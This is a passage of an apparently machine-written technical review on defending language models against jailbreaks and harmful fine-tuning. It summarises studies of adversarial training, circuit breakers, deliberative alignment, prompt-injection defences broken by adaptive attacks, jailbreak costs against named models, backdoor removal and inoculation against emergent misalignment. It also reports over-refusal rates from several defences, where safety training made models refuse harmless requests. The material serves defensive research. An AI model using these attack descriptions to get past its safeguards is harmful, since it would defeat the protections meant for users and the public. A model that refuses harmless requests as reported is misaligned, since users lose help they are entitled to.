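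Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were deliberately more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. It also reports that paid testers who had to approve each command themselves stopped only 13.6% of the planted commands, and did worse as the session went on. A monitor that misses 11% is a large improvement on that. But each planted command was clearly dangerous by itself, so the test is a poor guide to tasks that someone has divided into harmless-looking parts.

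It is also hard to decide what counts as a miss. Two of the biology cases in Anthropic's September report could be counted as total failures of the classifier or as no failures at all. They involved research on venoms and toxins that could lead to painkillers or to weapons. The classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons of mass harm. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts for breaking its rules on supported countries, and it does not claim that the researchers meant harm.

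Providers could still learn more than they have published by running realistic test campaigns, divided over many sessions and accounts, against the monitors they use. They could also check the operations that outsiders report to them and count how many their own systems had already flagged. If outsiders found 20 operations and the monitors had flagged 12 of them, that would suggest a detection rate of about 60%, at least for the kinds of operation that outsiders can discover. The Central African case would count as a miss, but one case isn't enough to estimate a rate.

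## Training models to withstand adversarial prompts

Monitors often lack the context to recognise misuse, and they can't protect an open-weight model that someone runs elsewhere. Developers therefore also try to make a model's refusals harder to defeat. They attack the model during training, teach it to stop partway through a harmful reply, disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful replies, or train it to reason about written rules. Each method did well in its inventors' tests but has usually done less well in later tests by other people. Some of the gains come from the model also refusing harmless requests.

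### A minimum over a maximum

In adversarial training, developers repeatedly attack a model while training it and teach it to respond well under attack. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the general objective as

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈T(x) L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In this formula, a training example consists of an input x and the developer's desired output y, drawn from a dataset D. The attacker may change the input by any δ in T(x), the set of permitted changes. f_θ is the model with weights θ, and L is the loss. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging permitted change. E averages this loss over the dataset, and the outer minimization finds the weights that make the average as small as possible. In practice, training alternates between searching for damaging changes and updating the weights, because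 each update gives the attacker a slightly different model to attack.

The objective covers only the changes included in T(x), so a model trained against meaningless suffixes may not learn to resist persuasion. No one can compute the true maximum for a language model, so training uses the worst attack that a limited search finds.

Refusal also needs a more specific loss. Someone attacking an image classifier may be satisfied with any wrong label, but someone attacking a language model wants a particular kind of reply. The inner search therefore looks for the δ that makes a chosen harmful reply ŷ most likely, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce

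−log f_θ(y | x + δ) + log f_θ(ŷ | x + δ) − log f_θ(y′ | x′)

The first term falls as the refusal y becomes more likely under attack, and the second falls as the harmful reply becomes less likely. The third term trains the model in the ordinary way to give a good answer y′ to a harmless request x′. Without this term, a model can reach a low loss by refusing everything.

### Attacking text, embeddings or activations

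The main variants of adversarial training differ in what the attacker may change. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) let the attacker change the text by searching automatically for suffixes. Finding one suffix took about 20 minutes on one graphics card, far too slow to repeat at every training step, so their method, R2D2, kept a pool of attacks and improved a few at a time as the model changed. Training a seven-billion-parameter model still took 16 hours on eight cards.

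The suffix search succeeded on 5.9% of requests to a model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike the one used in training, such as those in which a second model rewrites the request. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that training might have to include several kinds of attack.

Embeddings are cheaper to attack than text. Before doing anything else, a model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. There is nothing halfway between two words, so a search over text has to try one substitution after another. Embeddings can change by any amount, and the gradient shows directly which small change makes the harmful reply more likely. Xhonneux and colleagues allowed each token's embedding to move by at most a distance ε:

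T(x) = {δ : ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i}

In total, the training took 299 times less computation than R2D2. It helped against real prompts in five models with two to seven billion parameters, even though most altered embeddings don't correspond to any text a user could type. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. For a simplified model, it derives an upper limit on the error under text attacks that falls as the embedding changes allowed in training get larger.

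Latent adversarial training moves the attack further inside, to the activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat the model as two functions, where f turns the text into activations and g turns the activations into a reply. In slightly simplified form, they train the weights on

min_θ Σᵢ L(g_θ(f_θ(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

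where each δᵢ is a limited change to the activations, chosen to make a harmful reply likely. They reasoned that activations represent meaning more abstractly than words do, so one disturbance there might stand in for many differently worded attacks.

They tried a combination of embedding and latent attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared it with extra refusal training that involved no attacks:

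| Attack | Original model | Extra refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Optimised suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus a suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The extra refusal training alone produced much of the improvement, except against rewritten requests. Adding the attacks took nine times as much compute as plain refusal training, while R2D2, which the researchers ran on a Llama 2 model, took more than 6,500 times as much. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests. However, the researchers found prompts by hand that got past its defences. They also report that latent training helped them remove backdoors without knowing the trigger, which ordinary adversarial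 training had failed to do in *Sleeper Agents*.

### Coverage, and its price in over-refusal

Testing one attack at a time can hide a weakness, because a real attacker will try another when the first fails. *MixAT* (2025) therefore counts the defence as having failed on a request if any of seven attacks succeeds, including sending the request unchanged. The table shows its results for Zephyr-7B, an open model that rarely refuses. XSTest is a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, so a low figure in the last column means the model over-refuses.

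| Attacks used in training | Persuasive rewording | Optimised suffix | Any of the seven | XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 65.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Embedding changes | 40.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Latent, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 62.5% | 45.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Latent, with ordinary examples mixed in | 30.0% | 20.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
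| Persuasive rewording | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Embedding changes on top of persuasive rewording (MixAT) | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT plus suffixes | 0.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2 stopped every suffix but let through most persuasive requests, and training on persuasion left the model open to suffixes. MixAT combines two kinds of attack by setting

T(x) = {x′ + δ : x′ is a rewording of x, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}

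so that the embedding attack starts from a request that is already persuasive. This worked much better than either kind alone, including against attacks that the training had not used.

The comparison may be unfair to latent training because *MixAT* uses its own trained versions of both latent models in the table. On Llama-3-8B, its version failed under at least one attack for 67.5% of requests, while the released version failed for 40.0%. The success rates are also all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test set of only 40 requests.

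The last column shows how much of the protection comes from refusing more requests of every kind. R2D2 answered only a third of the XSTest questions and only 30% of a second set of harmless requests, such as asking for a story, that had the same grammatical form as the harmful requests in training. The original tests of R2D2 had found only a modest loss of ability. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that earlier evaluations used the model's chat formatting when measuring safety but not when measuring usefulness. The model had learned to refuse when that formatting appeared together with a certain style of sentence, and the usefulness tests never included that combination.

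MixAT has a milder version of the same problem on Zephyr and a worse one on Llama-3-8B, where the share of XSTest questions answered fell from 98.0% to 40.0%, too low for public release however well the model resisted attacks.

Researchers measure over-refusal with the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses XSTest and a newer set called FalseReject, both made up of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The rate depends heavily on the set used. After embedding training, Zephyr refused 2.5% of the plainly innocent requests and 49.2% of the XSTest questions. A low rate on everyday requests is therefore weak evidence of how the model will treat nurses, novelists or security staff, whose legitimate questions often resemble harmful ones.

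*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theory and experiments from 2025 suggesting that training on short adversarial suffixes also protects against much longer ones, with the protected length growing as the square of the training length. This would save a lot of computation, but it doesn't protect against attacks that don't use a suffix.

### Recovering after a harmful opening

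If refusal depends mostly on the first few words of a reply, a natural remedy is to show the model how to refuse later. Qi and colleagues, who described shallow refusal in 2024, tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They took a harmful request x and a harmful answer h, cut the answer off after k tokens, and attached a refusal r. The resulting text starts to comply and then abruptly stops. The training objective was

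min_θ α · E[−log π_θ(r | x, h_≤k)] + (1 − α) · E[−log π_θ(y′ | x′)]

Here π_θ is the model's probability for a text and h_≤k is the part of the harmful answer that the model has supposedly already written. Half of the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was anywhere from 1 to 100. The second part trains the model to keep giving its original answers y′ to harmless instructions x′, and α sets the balance between the two. Only 256 harmful examples were needed for these results:

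| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, two test sets | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, two test sets | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |

The method did best against forced openings, the attack it most resembles. Nearly a fifth of the suffix attacks still worked, so a deeper refusal makes these attacks harder but does not prevent them. The method seemed to worsen answers to ordinary instructions only slightly. The model's answers beat those of an older reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. This comparison does not measure how the model handles borderline requests.

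Models may be able to recover even later in a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that the internal signal of harm grows clearer as a harmful reply continues, at least at the formatting tokens where it is easiest to measure. A model therefore has more information it could use to stop late in the reply, when an ordinary model is least likely to do so. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* deepened refusal by changing the order of preference training, without any recovery examples, and its models resisted forced openings better.

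Attacks that force the opening of a reply still work against some models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that one such attack succeeded 99.6% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model. A leading developer therefore released a model in 2026 without an effective defence against a weakness that researchers had described two years earlier, along with a partial remedy that needed little extra training. DeepSeek may not have used recovery training, so the result doesn't show that recovery training fails.

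### Circuit breakers

Adversarial training has to anticipate attacks. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to avoid this by training on harmful replies instead. Thousands of prompts may lead a model to write the same dangerous text, but the model presumably has to pass through similar internal states each time. If those states no longer produce usable text, it shouldn't matter which prompt led to them.

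The method has three steps:

1. Collect a set of harmful replies and a set of conversations whose handling should stay the same. For a model that already refuses well, the harmful set omits the requests and keeps only the replies, since otherwise the activations might reflect refusal instead of harm.
2. Freeze the original model and give a copy of it a trainable LoRA correction. Run the same text through both and compare their activations at chosen layers.
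3. Train the copy so that its activations on harmful text point in an unrelated direction, while those on the other text stay where they were.

If h_orig and h_new are the activations of the original and the copy, the two losses are

L_harm = max(0, cos(h_new, h_orig)) on harmful replies

L_keep = ‖h_new − h_orig‖ on everything else

and training reduces c₁L_harm + c₂L_keep. The maximum with zero stops the training from pushing the activations further apart than a right angle. At first all the weight is on L_harm. It then shifts gradually, until both losses count equally at the end. When the finished model begins a harmful reply, its activations leave their usual path, and the reply breaks off or turns into nonsense.

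In the original tests, the average success rate across nine attacks and plain requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The success rate of forced openings on Llama fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Scores on standard ability tests fell by less than 1%. On a set of everyday conversations, refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama.

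Zou and colleagues also tried training on a single category of harm at a time. Protection was best within that category, and training on cybercrime carried over to other categories less well than training on broader ones did. The method therefore needs examples of the harm, though not of every attack. In another experiment, they left the model's weights unchanged and trained a small classifier to monitor its activations and halt harmful replies. This lowered average attack success on Llama to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers on the same five tests. Much of the benefit may therefore come from checking the reply continuously as the model writes it, whether or not the weights change. However, the attacks were not designed to evade the classifier, so its true performance could be much worse.

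A few weeks later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, examined the claim they found most surprising. The original paper reported that an attack allowed to alter embeddings without limit succeeded only 15.7% and 9.6% of the time on two models, although attacks with that much freedom nearly always succeed in other fields. Schwinn and Geisler improved the attack slightly and got success rates of 57.2% and 51.7%. When they also counted several replies per request, they reached 100% on both models.

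The attack needs access to the weights, so its success has little bearing on hosted products. It also reached a 100% success rate on three other open models, so circuit breakers had not made models more vulnerable. But open-weight models most need this kind of defence, and for them the result is fairly damning. The original figures were low because the attack used to measure them was weak.

### Reasoning over written rules

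Refusal training normally teaches by example, and the model has to infer the policy. In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company describes teaching its reasoning models the text of the policy itself and training them to think about it before they answer. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, set out the steps:

1. Developers collect harmful and harmless requests, sort them by safety category and write rules for each category.
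2. A capable reasoning model receives each request along with the relevant rules. It writes out its reasoning and then an answer.
3. A reward model scores the results, and the developers discard the poor ones.
4. They delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The model has to learn to recall the rules, because they are no longer in front of it.
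5. Reinforcement learning then rewards safe answers.

Deleting the rules also reduces the compute needed to run the model, since including a full policy would make every prompt long. Even with the policy in the prompt, the model might overlook the relevant rule.

The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach may apply to AGI* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, o1 had the best combined score for resisting jailbreaks and answering permitted requests, ahead of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The tests counted over-refusal as a failure, but they can't show how much of the lead came from the written rules, because o1 differed from the other models in many other ways.

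Outside researchers had to reconstruct the method before they could study it. *STAR-1* (2025) supplied a training set of about a thousand examples and written policies for eight categories of harm, each with an objective and rules for responding. Pathmanathan and Huang used a dataset of 41,000 examples to train six small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on reasoning from several larger or smaller "teacher" models.

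A safer or larger teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. Weak teachers seriously damaged students' general ability, and the 14-billion-parameter student lost roughly half its score when it learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. Students also kept some of their earlier unsafe behaviour, even when they had learned to reason about safety. For many of the requests a student failed, more than half of eight new replies were safe.

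This variation can help a defender. The researchers generated eight replies to each request and compared the student's final activation with the one its base model had for the same text:

similarity = cos(h_student, h_base)

Unsafe replies tended to have a higher similarity, as if the model had fallen back on its old behaviour. Choosing the reply with the lowest similarity cut attack success by 28% to 35% on three tests. It also lowered scores by 7.6% in mathematics and 11.4% in general knowledge, which is more than the "minimal loss" that the paper describes. An attacker who can retry a request also benefits from the variation between replies, since they need only one unsafe reply.

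These findings are a limited guide to OpenAI's models, which could already reason well and were trained on reasoning like their own. The students here were small models that imitated a different model's reasoning, and that imitation probably caused much of their loss of ability. More generally, the reasoning may not determine whether a model refuses or complies. Ri and colleagues' experiments suggested that in open models this is usually settled before the model has written much of its reasoning. Deliberative alignment could still work if training on reasons also changes that early decision.

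*Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) provides better evidence that reasons generalise. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on different kinds of material and then tested their conduct. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated its misbehaviour in a test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well. Training on cases similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so explanations generalised better than cases did. However, the experiments measured the model's own misconduct rather than its resistance to jailbreaks, and a model with sound principles may still be misled by a false reason for a request.

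### What adaptive attacks did to published defences

Most of the original results in this section come from tests against fixed collections of attacks or general-purpose searches. An adaptive attacker studies the defence first and keeps adjusting the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences this way, using automated searches and an online competition with over 500 participants. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The research team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

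| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a carefully optimised safety prompt | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupt the internal states behind harmful replies | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions hidden in data | Every case tested |
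| MetaSecAlign | The same, for models that use tools | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify inputs as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | The same | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether an input distracts a model from repeating a secret | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

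The earlier success rates were much lower. Fixed attacks had succeeded against the two defences in the first row as little as 1% of the time, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so misjudged replies don't explain the results. They gave the attackers generous computing resources because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. A defence that lengthened an attack from minutes to days would still count as broken, though it might deter many people. They also warn against ranking the defences by these percentages, since the tests differed.

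The study is narrower than its title suggests. Most of the defences deal with prompt injection, and only RPO and circuit breakers are mainly for jailbreaks. None of the defences uses adversarial training in which the attack keeps changing along with the model, as R2D2, embedding training and latent training do. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition only this kind of adversarial training gave real robustness, and only against the types of attack it included. *MixAT*'s results suggest that language models may follow the same pattern. Its 15% does not set an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve, though, because the seven attacks it was tested against were not designed to defeat it.

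### Where robustness stands

The best-defended products have become much harder to jailbreak. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested. But of two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, the later one took about 40 times as much expert effort to break for biological misuse. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the institute found large differences between companies and between kinds of request. It also counted how often systems complied, without checking whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

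FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, put a price on the difference in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject:

| System | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cybersecurity alone |
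| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The tools recombine known techniques, so someone could still invent a cheaper attack despite the high figures. For some models, an experienced attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the tools did alone. The figures describe models available in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer ones, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

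Neither comparison shows how much of the progress is due to better training. Both tested whole systems, in which a prompt may have to get past an input classifier, the model's own refusal and a check on the reply. A developer could isolate the effect of training by running the same attacks with the classifiers switched off. Without such a test, the best clue is how attack success varies by subject. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacks on the Fable models almost never worked for cybersecurity, which has its own classifiers, but attacks on Fable 5.1 often worked for psychological manipulation. This pattern is consistent with classifiers providing much of the protection on the most dangerous subjects, as is Anthropic's decision to train a new classifier in response to the Fable 5 jailbreak.

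Tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro show more directly how well trained refusals work with few other safeguards. In May 2026, Struppek and colleagues found that the model refused every harmful request when asked plainly, on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried three attacks that required no expertise in machine learning, and these succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject. One was a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous version of the model. It worked unchanged and took about 15 minutes to apply. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming, so the success rates were not inflated by compliant but useless answers, as many older ones were.

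## Protecting refusals while customers fine-tune a model

Training against jailbreaks assumes that the model's weights won't change afterwards. A fine-tuning service changes them for each customer, so refusals have to persist after training on data that the customer chose.

### What the provider controls

Because the provider runs the training, it can choose the loss and the learning rate, add its own examples, and test or repair the finished model before anyone uses it. But the customer supplies the rest of the training data, and screening can't catch every dangerous example in it.

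*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which most of the customer's examples teach an ordinary task, but some pair a harmful request with a compliant answer. The provider doesn't know which examples are harmful. It has its own collection of harmful requests, some paired with refusals and some with compliant answers, which it can use to prepare a defence.

Studies of this setting usually report a harmful score and accuracy on the customer's task. The harmful score is the share of replies to prohibited requests that a moderation model flags as unsafe. Task accuracy matters because a defence that stops the model from learning the task is no use to the customer.

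### Mixing in refusals

Training on the customer's data alone does nothing to preserve refusals. The simplest defence is to mix in harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the loss rises if the model forgets how to refuse. A method called Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples, and adds a penalty that limits how far the weights drift.

*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested Lisa on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 1,000 training examples, most of them school mathematics and 10% harmful. Lisa lowered the harmful score from 27.6% to 14.8% and slightly raised accuracy in mathematics. On Gemma-2-9B, however, it raised the harmful score from 27.3% to 32.2%.

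Li and colleagues also used about 10% harmful data in their survey's tests, but their training did far more damage. Without a defence, two models with three and four billion parameters had harmful scores of 89.0% and 90.0%. Lisa lowered these to 78.5% and 77.5%. Lisa's benefit evidently depends heavily on the model and the training setup.

Adding good data can also hide a problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when one question was changed to mention fishing, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The good examples were ordinary recipes, not refusals, so this is only indirect evidence about Lisa.

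### Restraining the opening words

Another group of defences limits how far training can move the model from its original behaviour. The researchers who described shallow refusal in 2024 proposed protecting the first few words of the reply. For a training example with prompt x and answer y, their loss is

−Σ_t (2/β_t) · log σ(β_t · log(π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_orig(y_t | x, y_<t)))

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_orig is the model before fine-tuning, y_t is the token at position t, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The number β_t sets the strength of the restraint at each position. The formula is easier to understand through its gradient, which is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for each token multiplied by

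w_t = 2σ(β_t · log(π_orig(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)))

At the start, the two models assign each token the same probability, so w_t is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As a token becomes more probable than it originally was, w_t shrinks, and does so faster where β_t is larger. The researchers set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has made a token ten times as probable, w_t is about 0.02 at the second to fifth positions but 0.89 at later positions.

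After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 88.9% of the time with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the constrained loss. For Gemma-1.1-7B, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. When the models were fine-tuned on harmless data, the constrained loss lowered Llama's accuracy in mathematics from 41.7% to 37.4% but did not lower Gemma's.

The loss did much less well when Liu and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 10% harmful data, alongside Lisa and their own method, Surgery:

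| Defence | Mathematics: harmful score | Mathematics: accuracy | News classification: harmful score | News classification: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 64.7% | 31.0% | 90.3% |
| Lisa | 14.8% | 69.5% | 22.7% | 91.0% |
| Restrained opening | 17.6% | 67.6% | 29.2% | 84.1% |
| Surgery | 8.9% | 68.5% | 7.4% | 88.6% |

The defence worked better on mathematics than it first appears. Training on clean mathematics data, with no harmful examples, already gave a harmful score of 15.1%. Against that baseline, restraining changes to the opening of the reply removed about four fifths of the increase that the harmful examples caused. In news classification the defence hardly helped and it lowered accuracy, probably because the whole answer is a word or two, so it restrains the same words the customer wants to change. Kazdan and colleagues' attack alters more of the reply than its opening,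 which is another reason not to rely on this defence alone.

SaLoRA limits how LoRA can change a model's weights, allowing only changes at right angles to the directions that matter most for safety. In Li and colleagues' tests with 5% harmful data, it lowered attack success only from 96% to 84% on a small Llama model and from 94% to 88% on a small Qwen model. After fine-tuning on harmless data, both models refused 99% of harmful requests, but ordinary LoRA had left little room for improvement, with refusal rates of 95% for Llama and 99% for Qwen.

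### Giving suspicious examples less weight

Antibody, the method that gives Nguyen and colleagues' paper its title, tries to keep the model from learning much from harmful examples in the first place. It begins during safety training, before any customer uploads data. The provider trains the model to refuse while also reducing

L_harm(θ) − min L_harm(φ), over all weights φ within a distance ρ of θ

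where L_harm is the loss on harmful answers. This difference is the most that a small change to the weights could do to make those answers more likely. If it is close to zero, harmful examples produce only small gradients when fine-tuning starts. The provider also simulates a harmful training step and teaches the altered model to go on refusing.

During the customer's fine-tuning, Antibody compares the probability of each example's answer y_i with that of a standard refusal:

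r_i = log(π(y_i | x_i) / π(refusal | x_i))

It then gives each example in a batch the weight

w_i = exp(r_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/τ)

where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. A model that still refuses will give a harmful answer a low r_i. With τ = 1, an example whose r_i is 3 below another's gets about a twentieth of its weight. The provider recalculates the weights at every step, so no separate classifier is needed.

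Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest school mathematics. Antibody cut the harmful score from 23.9% to 1.2% and raised accuracy from 10.9% to 15.1%. Changing the safety training to shrink harmful gradients lowered the score to 13.0%, adding the weights lowered it to 4.4%, and training the model to refuse after a simulated attack lowered it to 1.2%. The score stayed between 0.9% and 1.3% as the harmful share rose from zero to 25%. With 20% harmful data, it was below 1% on Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with no loss of accuracy.

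Antibody's result was much worse when the customer's task was to follow general instructions. The harmful score was 24.2% with Antibody, 11.4% with Lisa and 39.5% without a defence. General instructions look more like harmful requests than mathematics problems do, so the weights may separate them from harmful requests less well. Training on this task was also longer, and the result comes from a single run.

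The weights also depend on the model being likely to refuse the harmful examples. Harmless-looking data designed to weaken refusals contains no requests that the model would refuse, so Antibody would probably not give it less weight. The tests used openly harmful examples.

### Acting on attention

Surgery looks for signs of harmful learning in the model's attention heads. Many heads direct a large share of their attention to one token, usually the first, even when it carries little meaning. Researchers call this an attention sink. Liu and colleagues measured the average attention α_h that each head h pays to the sink token and compared harmful answers with refusals:

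d_h = α_h(harmful answers) − α_h(refusals)

They then fine-tuned the model on the customer's loss plus a penalty,

L_customer + λ · (1/H) · Σ_h max(0, d_h)

where H is the number of heads and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Heads with a positive d_h raise the loss, so training pushes them towards zero or below.

When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Surgery lowered the harmful score from about 27% to 8.9% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 8.2% on Gemma-2-9B and 11.3% on Qwen2.5-14B. Accuracy in mathematics rose by 3.8 points on Llama and changed by at most one point on the others. Training took slightly longer, at 0.24 hours instead of 0.19.

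The explanation is less certain. As the harmful share of the data rose from zero to half, the number of heads with a positive d_h in a model trained with Lisa increased only from 553 to 580. Liu and colleagues also switched off groups of heads to test for a causal effect, but the paper reports in one passage that switching off the positive heads made the model less harmful and in another that it made the model more harmful. The penalty may work partly because it exposes the model to harmful answers and refusals throughout training, whatever role the sinks play.

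Surgery also failed when the learning rate was much higher. The model's harmful score rose to 23.3% and its accuracy in mathematics fell to 6.2%, so it was of little use for the customer's task. Under the same conditions, another defence, AsFT, kept 71.7% accuracy with a harmful score of 19.3%. This weakness is less serious in a fine-tuning service than for released weights, because the provider can limit the learning rate.

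The tests of Antibody and Surgery also favoured the defender because both papers took the attacker's examples and the defender's practice examples from versions of BeaverTails, a public dataset. A real attacker can write something different. Accuracy in mathematics or news classification wouldn't show whether a defence had made the model refuse harmless requests more often. The largest model in either set of tests had 14 billion parameters.

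### Inoculation and preventative steering

Some defences are meant to stop a model from generalising too widely from a customer's data, as happens in emergent misalignment. In inoculation prompting, the provider adds to the training examples an instruction that explicitly asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first showed the effect with a harmless case, training GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the finished model answered in English but often still used capitals.

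They argue that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9, the loss on that word falls from about 4.6 to 0.1, and the model has little left to learn from it. In one test, the researchers used an instruction that relied on an invented fact, and it worked only after they had taught the model that fact.

Inoculation with a single instruction that described the assistant as malicious substantially reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. Inoculation also made a planted trigger much less effective when the instruction said that some unusual token would cause bad behaviour, even if it didn't name the token. An instruction that didn't mention a trigger at all did little. A provider therefore needs a fairly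 good idea of what might be wrong with the data.

The right cue can bring the unwanted trait back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that made it identify itself as Hitler in 31% of replies to a question with a particular format. Inoculation lowered this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. When they put the inoculation instruction back, the rate was nearly 100%. Some instructions with the opposite meaning also revived the behaviour.

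In another experiment, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers reduced the problem but did not remove it. When the prompt included the inoculation instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own false answers to trivia questions, and 21.6% after training on another model's. Customers of a fine-tuning service write the prompts, so a malicious customer could supply the instruction, though inoculation may still protect an honest customer from causing misalignment by accident.

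*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) relays a possible explanation. If every training example has the same added instruction, the model may learn to show *any* trait only when something like that instruction is present. Some of the apparent success would then come from the difference between training and testing. The paper reports substantially fewer unexpected triggers with its adapter-based alternative. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) inoculated only part of the data, and the unwanted trait leaked less than with standard inoculation in all 36 comparisons. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the inoculation to an earlier stage of training and used an invented word, but every related cue it tested still raised misalignment.

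Preventative steering applies the same idea to a model's activations. The provider finds a direction v associated with an unwanted trait and, during training only, replaces each activation h at chosen layers with

h + a · v

where a sets the strength. The added push already supplies the trait, so the weights have less reason to change in that direction, and the provider removes the push afterwards. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), which compares the two methods, describes inoculation as a defence at the level of the data, with no change to the activations.

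*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that steering of this kind reduced emergent misalignment by about 95%. A penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions was equally effective but seriously hindered learning when the customer's task required a large change in behaviour. The paper concluded that mixing in carefully selected safety examples was the best option overall, because the model could still learn its task. Dubiński and colleagues' later results on mixed data make that conclusion less certain.

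### Repair, and attacks from another phase

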